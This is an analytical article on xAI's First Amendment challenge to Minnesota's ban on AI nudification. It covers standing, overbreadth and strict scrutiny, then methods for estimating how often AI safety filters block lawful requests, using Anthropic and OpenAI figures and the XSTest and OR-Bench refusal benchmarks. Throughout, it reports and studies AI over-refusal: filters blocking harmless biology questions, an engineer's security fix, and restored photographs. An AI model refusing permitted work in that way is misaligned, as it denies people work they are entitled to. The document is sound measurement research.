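Before a court weighs the loss of speech, xAI must show that protected speech is at stake and that the company is entitled to challenge the loss of that speech. The Minnesota Attorney General disputes both points.

Minnesota argues that Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, is a tool and that only its users express anything. It quotes xAI's complaint, in which the company describes the output as "images and videos that users create". The state compares Grok Imagine to software for breaking copy protection and to code for making 3D-printed guns, both of which federal appeals courts have treated as functional and not as speech.

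The parties dispute whether xAI has standing, the right to bring a claim, to raise its users' rights. The state says xAI cannot represent its users because it forbids them to nudify real people, bans those who do, and has itself sued users. xAI replies that an overbreadth challenge is an exception to the usual rule, so it may raise other people's rights without proving that it engages in speech itself. The state accepts that the exception exists, but says it applies only when the challenger's interests match those of the absent speakers.

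The state's objection is strong where xAI's rules would have forbidden the image anyway, but weaker for political satire, which xAI has defended in court. For consensual nudes, its strength depends on what the rules prohibit. Constantin describes a ban on nude or sexualized images of real people without their consent, but the company declaration that the state quotes prohibits "nudifying real persons" and does not mention consent.

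Scholars also disagree about whether AI output is protected speech. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a generative model's output is nobody's speech, because the developer does not choose the particular message and the model has no rights. He accepts that people may have a First Amendment interest in using or receiving the output, but thinks this interest calls for milder scrutiny. In a paper for TechFreedom, Barthold treats training and guardrails as editorial decisions and considers the output protected. Cass Sunstein of Harvard took a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), arguing that AI itself has no free-speech rights but that restricting its output can violate the rights of people who speak through it or want to see what it produces.

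Sunstein's approach fits image editing best. A user who uploads a photograph and describes a change has supplied much of the content, and so has a better claim to the result than someone who asks a chatbot a question. Barthold's theory helps xAI less here, because the company's own editorial choice is to refuse nudified images of real people.

Under Salib's theory, a court might give little weight to the number of lost images. Under the other two theories the number matters, but a court would need to count only images that xAI would have allowed without the law.

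The parties also disagree about the level of scrutiny. Minnesota says the ban is content-neutral because it regulates a feature of a tool and targets harm, not ideas. But determining whether the ban covers an image requires looking at what the image depicts. The state cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule can require some evaluation of speech and still be content-neutral. In that case, an official had to read a billboard only to learn whether it advertised something located elsewhere, whereas under Minnesota's ban, what an image depicts determines whether it is forbidden.

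### The numbers on each side

The first three figures below come from xAI's complaint, and the state quotes them against the company. The fourth comes from an outside study that RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, described to Minnesota legislators. The last comes from xAI's report about its users in the state, which *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) relays.

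| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 suspended accounts | 2026, up to the July complaint | Accounts, not images |
| 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Same | Suspected child abuse material |
| 244 arrests | Same | People, not images |
| 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children | 11 days after the launch of an image-editing feature | An estimate of Grok's photorealistic output |
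| More than 10% more moderation | After the ban took effect | Image-editing prompts from Minnesota users |

The state treats xAI's suspensions and reports as proof that Grok produces unlawful material on a huge scale. They could equally be evidence that xAI is good at catching it, since the number of reports rises both with more abuse and with better detection. They also don't match the ban's scope, because a report of child abuse material could concern a picture a user uploaded, or one Grok generated without starting from a photograph of a real person.

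The outside estimate is more informative because it includes the share of all photos created. The 3 million sexualized images made up about 65 percent, which implies a total of roughly 4.6 million. But "sexualized" is not a legal category. A picture of a consenting adult in lingerie could be sexualized and lawful, and whether the ban covers it depends on what the original showed. RAINN gave legislators the estimate in late March, so it also doesn't measure how well xAI's protections worked by the time the law took effect.

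The state can most confidently call the images of children unprotected, but they make up less than 1 percent of the sexualized total. Its claim that unlawful uses dominate therefore depends on the other 2.98 million or so images, and nobody has reported how many of them the depicted person agreed to. RAINN told legislators that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were nonconsensual and sexually explicit. If that is right, consensual images are probably a small minority. But the figure covers manipulated images in general and may not hold for requests to one mainstream tool, especially if "intimate part" includes the inner thigh.

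### Why "10 percent more moderation" is not a false-positive rate

After the ban took effect, xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions that applied only there. The increase in moderation that xAI reported is the most direct evidence in the case of how the law changed the filter. Ticong gives no baseline for the increase and no breakdown of the prompts, and both are needed to calculate a false-positive rate from it.

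Suppose Minnesotans send 100,000 image-editing prompts in a month, 95,000 of them are lawful, and the number of blocked prompts rises by 10 percent. The table shows how much the false-positive rate would rise under different assumptions.

| Prompts blocked before | Extra blocks | Lawful share of the extra blocks | Extra lawful prompts blocked | Rise in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.01 points |
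| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 0.09 points |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 0.21 points |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 1.89 points |

The largest result is 180 times the smallest. If xAI meant that the share of blocked prompts rose by ten percentage points, the number of extra blocks would be 10,000 whatever the baseline.

The baseline may also have been changing. Users complained in late April, before the governor signed the bill, that Grok was blocking harmless edits as well as explicit ones, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). A May 1 update reported that the blocks were easing, though inconsistently. The source is a roundup of Reddit complaints, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was. But if xAI was changing its filter nationwide that spring, the measured effect of Minnesota's law would depend on which earlier month the company chose for comparison. Comparing Minnesota prompts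 with Wisconsin prompts from the same weeks would avoid this problem, because a nationwide change would affect both states.

As with the library filters, repeated attempts could inflate the figure, and it would miss users who stopped asking because they knew the feature was disabled.

Even a good count of lawful prompts would combine two effects that matter differently in court. The next table separates them.

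| Edit that Grok refuses | Does the ban cover it? | Is the image protected speech? | What the refusal is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a classmate, made from a school photo | Yes | No, according to the state | The ban's intended effect |
| A realistic nude of a consenting adult, made from the adult's own clothed photo | Yes | Probably | A statute that prohibits too much |
| A restored family photograph | No | Yes | A company that blocks more than the statute requires |

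The state can argue that xAI is to blame for refusals like the last one. xAI answers that strict liability makes them sensible. If refusing a doubtful edit costs the company 50 cents in lost goodwill, and allowing a prohibited image costs $500,000, the company saves money by refusing any edit with more than a one-in-a-million chance of violating the ban. Real penalties would be less certain. If the state caught and fully fined only one violation in a thousand, the threshold would rise to one in a thousand. At that threshold, the company would still refuse about 999 lawful edits to stop one unlawful edit.

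A law that punished only carelessness would weaken this incentive, because a company that took reasonable precautions would not be liable for the rare image that got past them. The Supreme Court had the same worry in *Smith*, where a bookseller could be punished without knowing what was in the book. xAI says the ban will chill even providers that prohibit nudification and enforce that rule.

The Minnesota Attorney General replies that xAI clearly knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok, and so cannot disclaim responsibility for them. That supports holding xAI liable for the harmful images, but it doesn't address the lawful edits that a company afraid of liability would refuse. The 10 percent increase fits xAI's theory, but the same increase would appear if every extra block had stopped an unlawful image.

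### The missing count of protected images

Minnesota's main answer to xAI's overbreadth claim is that the company has not tried to quantify it. xAI's complaint gives precise figures for suspensions, reports and arrests, but describes the protected images only as "many" and the other uses as a "wide range". To support its request for an injunction, xAI submitted one declaration and one company policy.

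After *Moody*, this dispute could decide the case, because a court cannot judge a law as a whole without a record of what the law covers. The state cites five federal appeals decisions from 2026 that applied *Moody*. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit told challengers to develop a record of a law's "full set of applications". In *Terry v. Drummond*, the Tenth Circuit asked whether the unconstitutional applications were "substantially disproportionate to the statute's lawful sweep". The state says the Seventh Circuit took a similar approach in *Smiley v. Jenner*. The other two decisions, *Iowa Safe Schools v. Reynolds* and *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa*, matter most because they come from the Eighth Circuit, which is hearing xAI's appeal. Because the state chose these cases to support its side, they are evidence that courts enforce the requirement, but they can't be used to estimate how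 often challengers meet it.

The result could depend on how the court words the overbreadth test. In *Iowa Safe Schools*, as the state quotes it, the unconstitutional applications had to "substantially outweigh" the constitutional ones. If 40 percent of the images covered by Minnesota's ban were protected, that share would surely be substantial relative to the rest, but it wouldn't outweigh it. The state also cites a much stricter test in its brief, which requires a challenger to show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances. That test generally governs facial challenges outside the First Amendment, and xAI would fail it because the ban is plainly valid for at least some images of children.

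xAI would also have to count the right images. Its complaint mentions coloring pages, restored family photographs and advertisements for candles. The state correctly says that the ban doesn't reach such pictures, so even a million of them would add nothing to the number of unconstitutional applications. Yet it also faults xAI for failing to show how common these uses are compared with dangerous ones. That comparison might show that Grok is a useful product, but the overbreadth ratio concerns only images that the ban covers. The count that would help xAI is of covered images that are also protected, such as consensual nudes, swimwear edits and realistic satire. Refused family photographs could support the separate argument about strict liability, but only with evidence that the law caused the refusals.

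xAI is the party best placed to produce these numbers, because it holds the records of what users asked for and what Grok refused. It brought the case before Minnesota had enforced the ban, so at first it could offer only predictions. By the time of the October injunction, however, its Minnesota restrictions had been running for weeks. It could draw a sample of the edits they blocked and have lawyers sort them by the ban's definition and by constitutional protection, using the methods described in the next section.

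xAI's as-applied claim would need a smaller record, but the state says it fails too, because xAI has not alleged that anyone has applied the law to it unconstitutionally.

### The narrower law in *State v. Casillas*

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's older law against spreading real intimate images without consent because the law passed strict scrutiny. The court did not place such images in an unprotected category of speech, so the state overstates the decision when it cites it to argue that they are unprotected. Its strict scrutiny ruling supports Minnesota's claim to a compelling interest, but the new law lacks most of the features that made the older one narrow.

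| | Law upheld in *Casillas* | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Intentionally spreading a private sexual image | Letting users make a nudified image |
| Who is liable | The person who spreads it | The company that provides the tool |
| State of mind | Knew, or should have known, that the person depicted did not consent | None required, according to xAI |
| Consent | No crime if the person agreed to the image being shared | No exception |
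| Other exceptions | Include matters of public interest, medical treatment, research and education | Substantial human skill |

xAI argues that existing laws are less restrictive alternatives, including Minnesota's statute on deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the publication of intimate images. The state replies that these laws come too late, because the injury occurs when the image is made. It adds that more than half of victims do not know who made the image, so a law against individual offenders cannot help them. It also points to the volume of abuse that xAI itself reported while those laws were in force. This shows that the laws did not stop the abuse, but strict scrutiny requires a comparison, as in *Playboy*, and the state has no figures for how much abuse remains under the ban.

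Minnesota's ban would be harder to defend in a comparison with a narrower ban on the same tools, one that excused consensual images and punished only companies that had failed to take reasonable care. Like the present ban, the narrower one would apply before anyone made an image. The state could answer that software cannot verify consent and that abusers would lie. RAINN told legislators that fewer than half of the nudification apps in one study asked about consent. But by the state's account, the alternatives xAI has proposed are all existing laws, and neither side has estimated how many harmful images the narrower ban would let through or how many lawful ones it would protect.

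## How can the share of lawful requests a filter blocks be estimated?

To estimate how many lawful images Minnesota's ban stops, xAI would have to choose which requests to study, draw a sample, judge each request, and account for errors in those judgments. Any developer measuring its filter's false-positive rate has to do the same, and each choice can change the result severalfold.

### Choosing the population and the unit

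The population is the set of requests that the rate describes. For a challenge to a state law, it could be every image edit that users in the state requested in the three months after the law took effect. A rate for all of a company's traffic would be much lower, because its denominator would include millions of requests that the law could not apply to.

An average across all requests can also hide a group of users whose lawful requests the filter almost always blocks. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an outside test of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, using harmless exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

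The estimate also depends on whether it counts requests or sessions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Suppose each session contains 20 requests, and each request has an independent 0.25 percent chance of triggering the filter. The filter would then trigger in about 4.9 percent of sessions, and a company could truthfully report either number. The request is probably the better unit for narrow tailoring because it comes closest to a single piece of lost speech, but a court may also want to know how many people had lawful requests blocked.

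The count has to include every layer of filtering. A study that starts from a classifier's log of blocked requests will miss refusals that the model learned in training, because these look like any other answer.

Testers can also miss refusals by leaving them out of the denominator. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences and 82.8 percent of the toxins. Excluding such refusals, instead of counting them as warnings, changed the measured share of toxins caught by about a factor of ten. A developer that excludes refused requests from a false-positive study would discard errors the study is meant to count.

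### One filter, two very different percentages

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and the rest are lawful. Its filter blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 0.4 percent of the lawful ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| **Harmful** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **All** | 4,946 | 995,054 | 1,000,000 |

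The filter passes 99.6 percent of lawful requests, yet about 81 percent of the requests it blocks are lawful, or roughly four for every harmful one. A state defending a filter mandate would cite the first figure, while a company challenging the mandate would cite the 81 percent or the four-to-one ratio. If the company were instead offering its filter as an alternative to a ban, it would cite the 99.6 percent and the state would cite the error rate among blocks.

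Most of the blocks are wrong because harmful requests are so rare. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for medical tests, which works equally well for filters. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* the false-positive rate:

share of blocks that are right = (*c* × *h*) ÷ (*c* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*))

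With the numbers above, this is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.003996), or 19 percent. In the next table, the filter stays the same and only the number of harmful requests among the million changes.

| Harmful requests | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | False-positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 3,996 | 0.4% | 80.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 3,960 | 0.4% | 29.4% |

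If a court compared two companies' false discovery rates, it might therefore be comparing their users and not their filters.

### Sampling stopped and passed requests

Nobody can carefully label a million requests, so the tester needs a random sample. A simple random sample of 1,000 requests from the example would contain only about four wrongful blocks. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, would run from about 0.1 to 1 percent.

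Drawing the 1,000 requests from the 4,946 that the filter stopped is much more efficient. If 808 of them are lawful, the interval for the false discovery rate is about 78 to 83 percent. The company's logs record exactly how many requests the filter stopped, so the tester can scale up the result and estimate the false-positive rate at between 0.39 and 0.41 percent. That interval is nearly forty times narrower for the same amount of labelling.

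This shortcut works because almost every request in the example is lawful, so the tester can treat the total number of requests as the number of lawful ones. It would fail for requests such as those to undress a person in a photograph, where harmful requests might be the majority. The tester would then also have to label a sample of passed requests to estimate how many were lawful.

A sample of passed requests is also the only way to find trained refusals and missed harm. In the example, only 50 of the 995,054 passed requests are harmful, so a random sample of a thousand would probably contain none. Some filters make it possible to narrow the search. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a more accurate classifier. The filter refuses only 0.05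 percent of all traffic. Missed harm is probably most common among the requests that reached the second classifier and then passed. The tester would still need some requests from the other 94.5 percent, since harmful requests that the first check misses never reach the second classifier.

Repeated requests from the same user are not independent observations. If 100 people each rephrase the same blocked question ten times, the 1,000 blocks provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and an ordinary confidence interval will be much too narrow. One remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related items thousands of times and records how much the result varies. In a study of filters, each group would be one user's requests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used this method to resample its 82 papers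 10,000 times.

### The reference standard decides the result

After the tester samples the blocked requests, someone must decide which blocks were wrong. Anthropic's accounts of its own filters show how much the estimate depends on that decision.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity filter to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 will still hand over to a less capable model on virology, toxicology and molecular design, because such work is dual-use, meaning it could serve either medicine or weapons. The company counts blocks in the safety margin as false positives, but not blocks of dual-use work. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, defined false positives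 as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this definition would also exclude blocks in the safety margin.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic's cybersecurity policy has four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. For ordinary users, the filter is meant to block the first two. It also blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which people can run but whose source code they can't read. Anthropic accepts that some of these searches are innocent, but blocks them because attackers use the technique more often. When the filter blocks a researcher who is lawfully checking such a program for flaws, the company counts the block as correct.

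Suppose the 3,996 lawful requests blocked in the earlier example consist of 2,500 dual-use requests, 1,000 requests in the safety margin and 496 that the company never meant to block.

| What counts as a wrong block | Wrong blocks | False-positive rate | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only blocks the company did not intend | 496 | about 0.05% | 10% |
| Those plus the safety margin | 1,496 | about 0.15% | 30% |
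| Any block of a lawful request | 3,996 | 0.4% | 81% |

The filter is identical in every row. Biek's study of the Tacoma library showed the same effect on a smaller scale. The error rate he measured doubled when he switched from the filter company's definitions to the library's policy.

A court would need a standard closer to the last row, though even that isn't quite the constitutional one. For example, asking for working attack code may be lawful even though courts disagree about whether the code is speech or merely a tool. Lawyers could label each block in a sample as protected, unprotected or disputed. If they labeled 700 of 1,000 blocks protected, 110 disputed and 190 unprotected, the tester could report that between 70 and 81 percent of the blocks stopped protected speech. Reporting this range would be more honest than labeling every request either protected or unprotected, and it would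 show the judge how much of the result depends on an unsettled legal question.

The labellers may need to see the answer as well as the request, because the request alone may not show whether the answer would be a general explanation or a usable recipe. If an input classifier stops a request, no answer exists, but the developer can produce one by running the request through the model in a secure setting with the filter off. It's also better if the labellers don't know which requests the filter stopped, because knowing could sway them.

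Another company's moderation system wouldn't provide a neutral standard for judging a filter, because such systems disagree with one another. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania gave seven systems the same 1.3 million synthetic sentences. Each sentence made a statement about "all" or "some" members of one of 125 groups, and some sentences also urged hostility or harm. The systems agreed more often on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on statements about education, class and personal interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs as harmful even in friendly sentences, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment.

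The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may agree more. But even if all seven systems agreed perfectly, they could still flag a sentence that the government may not ban, because hate speech isn't on the Supreme Court's list of unprotected categories. Fasching and Lelkes are now collecting data that would let them compare the systems with American legal definitions of unprotected speech.

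### Correcting for mistakes in the labelling

Lawyers are expensive, so a tester may have them label a few hundred blocks and use an AI model as the judge for the rest. The lawyers' labels then form a calibration set, which shows how often the judge is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of truly wrong blocks that it recognizes as wrong, and its specificity is the share of right blocks that it recognizes as right. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, uses these to correct the judge's total:

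corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recognized 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones, a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. An equally good judge would label about 71 percent of the blocks in the earlier example as wrong. The correction gives (0.710 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or 81 percent, which is the true figure.

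The correction makes the interval wider because the tester has only estimates of the judge's error rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. For 1,000 blocks and a calibration set of that size, the interval is about 72 to 89 percent, compared with 78 to 83 percent for perfect labels. Most of the extra width comes from estimating sensitivity from only 70 examples.

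More calibration labels would narrow the interval, especially if the tester chooses them well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind narrows the interval faster. In one of their examples, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity needs about 200 calibration labels to narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points.

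No correction helps much when a judge is used to detect something very rare. If the tester uses the same judge to search the passed traffic for wrongful trained refusals, and these make up 0.4 percent of answers, the judge will correctly flag about 0.35 percent of answers and mistakenly flag another 3.2 percent. Subtracting the mistakes requires knowing their rate precisely, but three mistakes in 94 calibration cases are compatible with a rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 9 percent. If the judge happens to flag less than 3.2 percent of answers in total, the formula gives a negative number, which the peer-review study would have set to zero. A lawyer could then report "zero wrongful refusals" when the judge was too inaccurate to detect them.

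The HIV example that Edwards and colleagues use has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, but the standard error, 3.7 percentage points, is larger than the estimate, mainly because the calibration data included only 32 people without HIV.

The judge must also make mistakes at the same rates on the new data as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator stays unbiased under some differences between the two datasets, such as a different share of wrong blocks, but not if the judge is worse at judging the new material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that a mismatch in the judge's error rates can cause severe bias when the judge is weak, and that comparisons between models can go wrong if the tester applies one calibration to all of them. An expert comparing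 xAI's filter with a rival's would therefore need separate calibration labels for each.

### When the tester finds no errors

A filter may wrongly block some lawful requests even if a tester finds no wrongful blocks. The rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials, gives an upper limit for the error rate in this case. If no errors occur in *n* trials, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper 95 percent limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is because a filter with error rate *p* makes no errors in *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

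The 45 clean results on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics are thus compatible with a filter that wrongly blocks up to 6.7 percent of such questions. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester would need 3,000 lawful requests without a block. One block among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16 percent.

The rule assumes that the tester drew the requests at random from the population in question. If a filter blocked none of 3,000 requests for recipes, that result would not show how often it blocks lawful requests from toxicologists.

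### What developers have published

The best-known figures from production use come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content, unrelated to the First Amendment. Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor a year later. OpenAI also reports on excessive refusals, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

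| Source | Published figure | What it is based on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | 0.38-point rise in refusals | 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users | A label for each extra refusal |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | 0.05% of queries refused | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Number of queries, labels, interval |
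| Anthropic, June 2026 | Triggers in under 5% of sessions | Fable 5 sessions | Split between right and wrong triggers |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Company tests across its products | Starting rate |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Block rates on defensive coding, in a chart | Cyber-related traffic from two older models | Sample size |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Over-refusal, in a chart | An evaluation of legitimate requests | A rate for ordinary traffic |

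The 2025 figure amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. If the classifiers caused all 19 and none replaced an earlier refusal, the interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues treat the increase as a rise in false positives. Some of the 19 users may really have been asking about chemical weapons, which would lower the classifiers' false-positive rate. But the figure excludes wrongful refusals by the underlying model, so users may have experienced a higher rate.

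The same paper also reports that an early prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, and that an improved version with different rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 percent in production. The 0.38 percent figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by more than a hundredfold, so a lawyer who cites an error rate for Constitutional Classifiers should say which rules and version it applies to.

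Cunningham and colleagues describe their 0.05 percent as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38 percent. But their own paper lists a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent for the previous-generation design, so the new one refuses about a third less. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038 and 0.036 percent. One likely reason for the gap between 0.38 and 0.073 is that the 2025 paper counted conversations and the 2026 paper counted queries. The rules and thresholds also differed.

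Even without labels, the 0.05 percent figure limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Wrongful blocks can't outnumber total blocks, so if nearly all queries are lawful, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05 percent under any reference standard. This is strong evidence for whoever defends the filter, but the figure covers only one layer, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also doesn't limit the false discovery rate, which could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. At this rate of blocking, 100 million queries would produce 50,000 refusals, and the judges in the library case cared more about the number of wrongly blocked pages than about percentages.

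Cunningham and colleagues obtained their figure from a shadow deployment, in which a new filter scores live traffic without affecting what users see. This is a good design for measuring false positives because users can't react to blocks they never experience, and the full answers exist for lawyers to examine. Anthropic could turn the flag rate into a false-positive rate by having people label a random sample of a thousand flagged exchanges.

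Anthropic's later figures are harder to use, because an 85 percent reduction in biology fallbacks could mean a fall from 4 percent of requests to 0.6 percent, or from 0.04 percent to 0.006 percent. The reduction is good evidence that the launch version blocked far more than the company considered necessary two months later, which matters if a challenger needs to show that a more precise filter was possible. But it can't show how much lawful speech the filter still blocks, particularly because Anthropic excludes dual-use research from its count of errors.

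For its September system card, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had an AI model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5. Because each model faced the same kind of work, the comparison is more informative than a raw block rate. But its accuracy depends on how well the AI model identified defensive sessions, and the card gives no sensitivity, specificity or correction with the chart. A separate test on searches for software flaws sampled traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked out. If those probes resemble the filter's first stage, the sample may leave out harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags but the probes don't.

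OpenAI warns that its main safety benchmarks are deliberately difficult and that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also runs them without its system-level safeguards, so they measure the model's trained refusals but not the classifiers around it. The benchmarks can show that one model improves on another, but multiplying their error rates by OpenAI's traffic would not give a valid estimate of how many people are wrongly refused.

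### Complaints, appeals and users who stop asking

A company that hasn't sampled its blocked requests may still know how many users complained or appealed. These counts are easy to collect and sometimes reveal serious mistakes, but they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

Most people who are wrongly blocked have little reason to appeal. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes how Claude's filter interrupted a software engineer who was making a security fix to their own product. Anthropic offers exemptions for security work, but by the engineer's account an applicant must wait several business days, show identification and give up any special limits on data retention, and may still be turned down. Someone with a one-line fix to make will probably do it by hand or use another model, so the wrongful block won't appear in any record of appeals.

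Suppose that 2 percent of wrongly blocked users appeal, and that 10 percent of blocked users with harmful aims do, because they are more persistent. The filter in the earlier example would then lead to about 80 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones. A company that decided every appeal correctly would uphold 46 percent of them, although 81 percent of its blocks were wrong. If it divided the upheld appeals by all lawful requests, it would report a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent, one-fiftieth of the true rate.

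*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99 percent of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglaries are at least rare, but the same result is much weaker evidence if only 10 percent answer. Before a company cites a lack of complaints, it should estimate what share of wrongly blocked users complain, for example by asking a random sample of them whether they did.

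A count of complaints also leaves out blocks and limits that users don't notice. The system card for the original Fable 5 described measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026) drew attention to a warning that users would never know when these measures were applied.

Even a random sample of current traffic misses people who have stopped asking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which gave biologists good reason to go elsewhere. A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a month, including 10,000 lawful biology questions, and its filter blocks 3,000 of those questions. If four-fifths of the biology questions move to a competitor, 2,000 remain and the filter blocks 600. Its false-positive rate falls from 0.3 to 0.06 percent, although the filter has not changed. Account suspensions have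 the same effect, because a suspended user's later requests never enter the data.

A tester can avoid much of this distortion by using requests made before the filter began to influence people. Anthropic partly does this by using traffic from older models, though those models had some cyber safeguards of their own. In the Minnesota case, xAI could randomly sample the image edits that users in the state requested before the ban and run them through both its old and new filters. Lawyers would then need to label only the edits that the old filter allowed and the new one stops.

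## What do refusal benchmarks show about overbreadth?

Only a developer can sample its own traffic, but anyone with access to a model can send it prompts and count the refusals. A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for this purpose, with a rule for deciding which replies count as refusals. The prompts include requests that a model should answer and usually some that it should refuse. Challengers who can't get a company's logs will probably offer benchmark scores instead.

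### How researchers built XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, while others set the violence in a video game or ask for a definition. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, became a request about killing a person, so a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse both.

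Three of the researchers graded the replies by hand.

| Model | Safe prompts refused fully | Safe prompts refused partly | Unsafe prompts refused fully | Unsafe prompts refused partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
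| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

The Llama 2 rows matter most for narrow tailoring. Without its original system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, Llama 2 fully refused far fewer safe prompts and still didn't fully comply with any unsafe prompt. Much of the overblocking therefore achieved nothing on this test. Meta dropped the system prompt after an early version of these results and other criticism. As with Cyber Patrol's corrections in the library case, this suggests that the developer agreed the refusals were a mistake. But XSTest included unsafe prompts only as a check on the safe ones, so Meta may have had reasons for the system prompt that the test could not detect.

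XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between leading models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. Researchers still use the benchmark as a basic check, for example in *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of a safety filter that adapts to different policies. A good score proves little, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can pass XSTest and still refuse other harmless requests. A cluster of failures is better evidence because it identifies a specific defect.

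Cui and colleagues automated the writing of prompts by having an open model with few safety restrictions produce 2,000 harmful ones in each of ten categories. They removed duplicates, then had the model rewrite each remaining prompt as five that were meant to sound harmful but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The result was 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts. The researchers also picked out about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

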